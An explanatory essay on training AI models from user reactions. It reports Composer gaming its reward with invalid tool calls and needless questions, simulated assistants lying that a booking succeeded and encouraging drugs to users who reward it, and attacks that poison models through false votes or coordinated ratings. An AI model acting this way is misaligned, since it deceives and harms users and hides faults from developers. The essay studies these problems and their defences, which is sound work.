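The definition of a rejection also affects what the model learns. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes similar training with another coding plugin, which records a rejection if the programmer makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, the plugin records a rejection even though the programmer hasn't judged the suggestion. If people pause longer over complicated suggestions, the model will learn to avoid those, even when they are good.

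### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, gives users more to judge. Cursor can retrain it on their reactions every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The gains are modest, and the measures are close to the reactions that Cursor trains on. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because they waited less. The two results still support each other. A friendlier tone might reduce complaints without improving the code, but it would do less to stop programmers from deleting code that doesn't work.

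Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first, described earlier, was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail. (Tool calls are the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs.) Because Cursor discarded those examples, an invalid call never earned a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. Attempting the task earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call counts as 0.

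Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1 in the invented example, attempting the task becomes the better choice. The exploit relied on the same arithmetic as Tab's decision to show nothing, but a programmer loses much more when an agent abandons a task than when Tab makes no suggestion.

The second exploit was harder to recognize because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, but it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking another question never became worse than editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and changed the reward function to stop the decline. Without that change, the rate of editing would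 have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argue that cheating is harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

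That last point assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is what the developer needs to find out. Composer's rewards did not fully capture it, which is why the exploits worked. The examples also don't show users exposing the cheating. Cursor found the excessive questions by watching the rate of edits, and it does not say that complaints led it to either problem.

The argument is more convincing for faults that programmers notice quickly. If Composer keeps making broken calls, the work doesn't get done, and people will object or leave. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. An agent that writes insecure code quickly could therefore earn better reactions than one that takes longer to write safe code.

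Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. It argues that user feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because people will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. They will also have more code to check at once, so they may notice a smaller share of the faults.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

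| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is large in relative terms, but it is only a rise from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses. The helpfulness score, from a model trained on paid annotators' preferences, fell by 16%.

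People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot trained on hearts started saying goodbye too early. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye again and again. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

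The extra goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If responses with a goodbye still received hearts twice as often as others, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues identify as the main change. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

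Users may have preferred the warmer chatbot. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators don't always share users' priorities, so a lower helpfulness score doesn't prove that users were worse off. They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts and also return more often, so this doesn't show that persuading people to give more hearts makes them stay.

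Hearts were a poor guide to accuracy and safety. The reward model was bad at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized valid refusals because people seldom give refusals a heart. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this bias. For future work, they suggest giving a response credit for predicted hearts only if it also has a high helpfulness score.

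Meta's later work on AI characters reached a more cautious conclusion. Nie and colleagues judged models of user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in live reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often don't rate a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward favours wordy answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common.
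- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognizing the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- Reward models pay too much attention to signs that the user was already happy earlier in the conversation.

How often a model asks clarifying questions can depend heavily on the details of its reward. Composer asked too many because asking them helped it avoid penalties, while Meta's chatbot asked fewer because users tended to send hearts at the end of a conversation. Neither reward measured whether the user's request was unclear.

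Bad habits don't always come from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model saw, so it could no longer reward them. The chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. This is another reason to be cautious about OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, since even a plausible link between a reward and a behaviour needs a controlled test.

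### Manipulating the users who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model might learn from approval in riskier conversations, with other language models playing the users and giving the feedback. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, with KTO, the method for learning from single good or bad verdicts.

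One simulation isolates the second factor in the complaint formula. A user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Since the assistant couldn't complete the booking, it could improve its ratings only by changing what the user knew or wanted. Admitting the error tended to bring negative feedback, and the assistant learned instead to say that the booking had succeeded, to discourage the user from travelling, or to carry on as if it had never tried.

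In other simulations, users asked about politics, considered a harmful action for the first time, or told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to agree with extreme political views, leave out the dangers of harmful actions and encourage the therapy users to give in to temptation.

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy simulation with two kinds of users. "Gameable" users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

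Random checks can easily miss such behaviour. If a model treats 2% of users badly, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of finding no examples. Standard tests can miss it too, because they don't contain the cues that trigger it. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Paid raters offer some protection against this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. In real conversations, users reveal a lot about themselves, and they are often the ones who rate the answers.

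The researchers tried two safeguards, with mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering the feedback.** A second language model removed conversations that it considered harmful before they could count as successes. This often helped, but in the booking simulation it replaced one deception with another. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

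Asking the model to reason before it answered didn't help much either. Its reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation under these conditions, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful advice, and they call the simulation about first-time harmful actions unrealistic. In the main therapy experiment, the background descriptions suggested that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to recognize. But the targeting persisted without that hint. The researchers didn't test real users because of cost and ethical problems, and they argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people would reward harmful answers.

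Ratings from real users give that argument some support. As described earlier, Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions. Those ratings don't show that a model learned to single out the users who gave them.

### When larger models exploit users more

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the simulations and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers used a separate language model to measure how much more each trained model exploited those users than the other half.

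One gameable user, an aspiring fashion model, asked about smoking to stay thin, and a trained chatbot said "you'd be a fool not to try". When a new parent asked about stress after a friend recommended smoking, the same chatbot suggested relaxation exercises and a visit to a healthcare provider.

The results support the finding that approval can teach a model to treat users differently, but also show that this doesn't always happen. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy simulation (a correlation of −0.84), but exploited users more in the general chatbot simulations (+0.81 for personal advice and +0.72 for politics).

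To find out why, the researchers changed the advice simulation step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger models and greater exploitation. The correlations came close to those in the therapy simulation only when the researchers also explicitly described the users' vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at responding to clear warnings, but also at detecting from someone's tone that they want approval.

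Safety training provided much of the protection in the therapy simulation. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so little or not at all. The safety-trained models could earn high rewards in harmless ways, such as asking users questions, which made harmful advice less necessary.

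The training method may also explain why some models resisted. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations and trained on the ten with the highest rewards and the ten with the lowest. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 160 conversations includes one, and it can enter the top ten if gameable users reward it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same prompt. At the same 1% rate, only about one group in 20 would include a harmful reply. Safety training that makes harmful replies rare therefore offers more protection under Eshuijs and colleagues' method, which has fewer of them to reinforce.

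A developer couldn't reliably predict from earlier tests which models would exploit users. One model with 4 billion parameters treated users the same at the start of training and nearly the same for the first half, but the difference then grew larger than in two smaller models from the same family. Most of the seven safety benchmarks didn't predict exploitation either. A sycophancy benchmark strongly predicted it for personal advice but not for therapy.

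These results come from fairly small models and simulated approval, and the language model that supplied the rewards agreed poorly with a second one about how satisfied users would be. The correlations may therefore not carry over to human feedback or to much larger systems.

Developers can still borrow a check from Williams and colleagues, who gave their trained chatbot two conversations that differed only in the user's described traits and compared the replies. A developer can run the same comparison before and after training on user feedback, using requests from the product and varying the user's confidence, tone or apparent need for approval. If the advice becomes more harmful for only one version of the user, the developer has found a problem that an average satisfaction score could easily hide.

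## Coordinated complaints and poisoned feedback

Users can manipulate a model that learns from their reactions, and the model can also end up manipulating them. Complaint flooding is when people coordinate to submit many complaints, which may all be true, in order to change a system's behaviour. Feedback poisoning means giving false feedback of any kind, possibly only praise, so that a system trained on it learns something wrong.

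### Why sparse feedback is cheap to swamp

In the 10,000-conversation example, 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down gave an approval rate of 47%. If 100 accounts each add a false thumbs-down, the rate falls to 23% (45 out of 195), although no genuine user has changed their mind. If they add false thumbs-up instead, it rises to 74%. Attackers only have to outnumber the users who press the buttons, who are about 1% of all users in this example.

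Attackers need even fewer accounts to target a single topic. If five honest users a month rate answers about oven temperatures, an attacker with six accounts can outvote them.

A random survey is much harder for attackers to swamp because they can't volunteer for it. If they control 1% of accounts, they supply about two of 200 answers, which can move the result by about one percentage point. But the developer has to pick users at random, not conversations. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to attackers who have 20 conversations each and everyone else has one, attackers will supply about 17% of a random sample of conversations.

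### Telling a campaign from an attack

Many people may send similar feedback at the same time for very different reasons:

| Kind of campaign | Example | Aim | Honest feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere campaign | Members of a patients' forum report that a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug | Get the answer fixed | Yes |
| Trolling | Users of the 4chan forum give CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings | Cause trouble | No |
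| Commercial sabotage | A seller falsely reports a competitor's products | Hurt the competitor | No |
| Deliberate poisoning | Spammers report spam as legitimate mail | Change what a filter learns | No |

The CNN and spam examples are real cases from *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview by Bursztein, a Google researcher. The overview also includes a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

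Patients might coordinate to report that a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, and their complaints might be true. If the developer deletes their feedback because they sent it together, the chatbot will keep giving the wrong dose. A pharmacist could check the answer in minutes, regardless of how many people reported it or why.

A coordinated campaign distorts the tally of complaints, since 300 reports from one forum don't make a fault 300 times as common as one that a single person reported. The developer can investigate the complaint fully but exclude the campaign when estimating how common the problem is. Protests about taste, such as those over GPT-4o, are also good evidence of what the protesters want, though not of what users in general want.

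### False reports at Gmail and Facebook

Gmail's users help train its spam filter by reporting messages as spam or not spam. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He counts at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any worked.

In earlier research, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Their attacker had more control than someone who can only press a report button, so the 1% figure doesn't apply directly to user reports.

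Facebook had a similar problem with reports of false news. Tessa Lyons, a product manager, said in 2018 that people often flagged true stories as false because they disagreed with the premise or wanted to hurt the publisher. The Washington Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news* reported that the company had begun to predict users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. PR Daily's *Facebook continues to fight fake news with user ‘trust scores’* reported that Facebook denied keeping a single central score for every user but confirmed that it had a system to reduce illegitimate reports.

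Of the two groups Lyons describes, people who report a true story because they disagree with it may sincerely think it is false, whereas people targeting a publisher don't care whether it is. Both kinds of report are wrong, so a score that measures accuracy treats them alike. That is reasonable when Facebook only wants to know which stories to check first, but a low score doesn't prove bad intent.

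### BlenderBot's hostile users

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to learn from the public, in August 2022. Within days it made offensive remarks, which Meta's head of AI research called "painful" in an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). By then, users had flagged 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed the conversations and found that about 30% of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. They put a conversation in this group if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary.

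People who were rude to the chatbot often rated it honestly. Paid annotators judged that 81% of the responses hostile users liked were good, compared with 92% for other users. For responses marked off-topic, the figures were 36% and 39%. Hostile users also rated a smaller share of the chatbot's messages. If Meta had thrown out all their ratings, it would have lost much genuine feedback, including feedback on how the chatbot behaves when people provoke it.

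The researchers trained reward models to predict whether annotators would call a response good:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, without suspicious users | 82.0% |
| Paid annotators' ratings | 88.8% |
| Annotators' ratings and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

Removing suspicious users helped only slightly. Either there was little false feedback or the filter missed most of it. Ratings from paid annotators worked much better, although there were only about a quarter as many. The comparison favours the annotators because the test measured agreement with other annotators. Still, it suggests that ordinary noise and differences of opinion did more damage than trolls.

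*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements say people are already trying to plant posts that AI research agents will pick up. These posts are not feedback, but anyone willing to write fake posts to promote a supplement would have the same reason to give a thumbs-up whenever a chatbot recommends it.

### Planting false claims with votes

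*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in an experiment that a single user's votes can teach a model false claims. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, like any other user, but couldn't write the answers or change the training data directly.

In the main tests, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. The researchers used KTO to train an open model with 7 billion parameters directly on the votes. The share of false answers rose from 5% to 65% in multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, and from 34% to 81% for false financial news.

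The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At these volumes, it answered from what it had known before training, without repeating the invented facts or false news. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. After the standard attack, however, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than teach it a new fact.

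Adding honest feedback only partly diluted the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers think this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones are about other things and don't counteract them. The attack also barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only that score wouldn't have noticed the attack.

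The experiment shows what could happen to a developer who trains on raw votes. It didn't test any company's safeguards, and some practices described earlier would make such an attack harder. Meta, for example, thins out very similar prompts and used predicted reactions only to select training examples. A limit on how much one account can contribute would also help, since all 200 poisoned examples came from the same user.

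### Limits, track records and delays

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. If an account's first thumbs-down counts as 1, its second as 1/2 and its hundredth as 1/100, 100 of them add up to about 5.2. In the running example, approval would fall from 47% to 45% instead of to 23%.

Limiting how much feedback each account can give does nothing against 100 accounts that each press the feedback button once. Bursztein says that such limits have helped create a black market in fake accounts. They also discard honest feedback from heavy users, and frequent reviewers can be more representative than occasional ones.

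**Weighting votes by each user's record** makes new accounts less useful to attackers. If each of the 100 false votes came from a new account and counted as a tenth of a vote, approval would fall only to 43%. But genuine new users' votes would also count less, and these users may notice problems that experienced users have learned to work around.

The developer also needs a way to tell which past reports were right. Facebook could send disputed stories to fact-checkers, but there is no equivalent check on whether a poem was good. Judging people by how often they agree with everyone else avoids this problem but penalizes anyone with an unusual, valid opinion. Facebook kept its scoring criteria secret, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Secrecy makes a score harder to game, but also harder to challenge if it is unfairly low.

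Looking for coordinated timing can reveal accounts that act together, but it can miss patient attackers who spread their votes over several weeks. Real faults also make many people complain at once, as they did when bugs affected Claude Code. A sudden burst of complaints is therefore a good reason to pause training and investigate, but not to delete the complaints.

**Delaying and testing updates** gives the developer time to notice an attack. According to the *BlenderBot 3* technical report (2022), Meta planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches instead of updating it continuously. Bursztein suggests running the old and new models on the same traffic and requiring the new one to pass a fixed set of examples.

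Waiting leaves users with known faults for longer. A fixed test also catches only the problems its designers thought of, and few designers would think to ask about an invented animal. The developer is more likely to find planted claims by comparing the old and new models on topics that received an unusual amount of feedback.

### Learning to ignore trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested methods that decide whom to trust during training. Simulated users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a model learned from the labels. The best method against ordinary trolls had three steps:

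1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train a model on the other parts and compare its predictions with the users' labels.
2. Discard everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often.
3. From the remaining users, discard only the individual labels that disagree.

The table shows how often the final model misclassified messages. In the second row, half the users were trolls who gave wrong labels 80% of the time. In the third, half the users submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize and labelled them all safe.

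| Users | No filter | Discard suspicious labels | Discard suspicious users and labels | Discard exactly the trolls' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half disguising unsafe messages as safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering examples by each user's whole record worked well against ordinary trolls because they lied repeatedly. However, nearly half of the examples it discarded were good, and it slightly increased the error rate when all users were honest.

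None of the methods beat ordinary training against the disguised messages, and most did worse. Checking labels one at a time caught only 12% of the false ones, probably because the model couldn't recognize the messages as unsafe. Ju and colleagues also point out that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

These tests used only about 200 messages, and a developer would rarely find that half of its users were trolls. In a check on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, considering the sender's other messages did help identify poor ones. But that check covered the quality of people's messages, not the honesty of their ratings.

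Like Cai and Li's filter for careless clicks, the method can also remove honest users whose opinions are unusual.

### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), tries to stop any one group from deciding the outcome. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues explain how the system predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

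predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u measures how generous rater u is.
- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for everything else. X shows the note if this is at least 0.40.

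The algorithm isn't told anyone's politics. It works out all the positions from the ratings, by finding the values that predict them best.

Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the scale and 10 are at −1. They are all equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.17, about the value in X's data. The table compares two notes, leaving out some adjustments that the real algorithm makes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
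| Helpful, according to the 90 | 100% | 80% |
| Helpful, according to the 10 | 0% | 80% |
| Helpful, according to everyone | 90% | 80% |
| Note's position (f_n) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Helpfulness (i_n) | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1 for the larger group and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.50 = 0 for the smaller group. The difference in viewpoint explains much of Note A's support, so i_n stays below 0.40. An earlier version of the system showed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, and it would have produced the opposite result for both notes.

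Adding more supporters from one side doesn't help a note much. If everyone who rates a note is at +1 and approves, nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the note is good or just appeals to that side. The algorithm penalizes large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it attributes most of the approval to the note's appeal to that side. In this example, i_n stays below 0.14 however many people approve.

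The approach seems to choose better notes than a simple vote. In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans' ratings of helpfulness also improved by about 10 points, and Democrats' by about three.

Attackers can still fake agreement, because the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from the ratings they choose to give. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The estimate leaves out X's other safeguards, such as checks for accounts that often rate the same notes. Some of the researchers work on Community Notes.

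X has since added another defence, which recalculates a note's score from ratings that X asked contributors to give and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts, because they can't choose when X will ask them.

The main drawback is that many good notes never appear. In data up to January 2025, only 7.9% of notes had qualified as helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated raters and found that the algorithm usually left over 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. If 5% to 20% of raters were hostile, they could suppress nearly all the helpful notes they targeted. The simulation results depend on assumptions about how people rate, but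 they show that a system designed to block false approval can make accurate notes easier to suppress.

### Whether a minority would be heard

Suppose a chatbot starts answering in tables that screen readers can't read properly. Blind users complain, and the developer asks other users to rate the complaint as they would rate a note. Most sighted users like the tables and rate the complaint as unhelpful.

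If blind users are 5% of raters and are spread evenly across the scale of viewpoints, i_n is 0.05 − 0.17, or −0.12. Under the 2022 rules, that is low enough for the algorithm to label the complaint unhelpful. If blind users are all at one end of the scale and everyone else is at the other, the complaint fails for the same reason as Note A. It passes easily if only blind users from both sides rate it, because i_n is then 0.83. But asking a random sample of users to rate it, which protects against flooding, would make most raters sighted again.

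So the method could silence a minority with a valid complaint. It would also stop a majority at one end of the scale from forcing through a change the other end opposed, but only if the scale measured what divided them. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still uses a single scale, which Selvam and colleagues say typically corresponds to political orientation. Truong and colleagues point out that people also differ by race, gender, age and class. Adding more scales might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm could look for agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

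Asking others to rate a complaint about a chatbot's answer would also usually mean showing them part of a private conversation.

Agreement across groups is a reasonable requirement before a developer changes a chatbot's tone or political behaviour for everyone, but it is a bad way to decide whether a complaint deserves attention. The developer can test the tables with a screen reader, and if the screen reader garbles them, the complaint is valid even if 95% of users disagree. The fix may not require agreement either, since the developer could offer plain text to the people who need it and keep the tables for everyone else.
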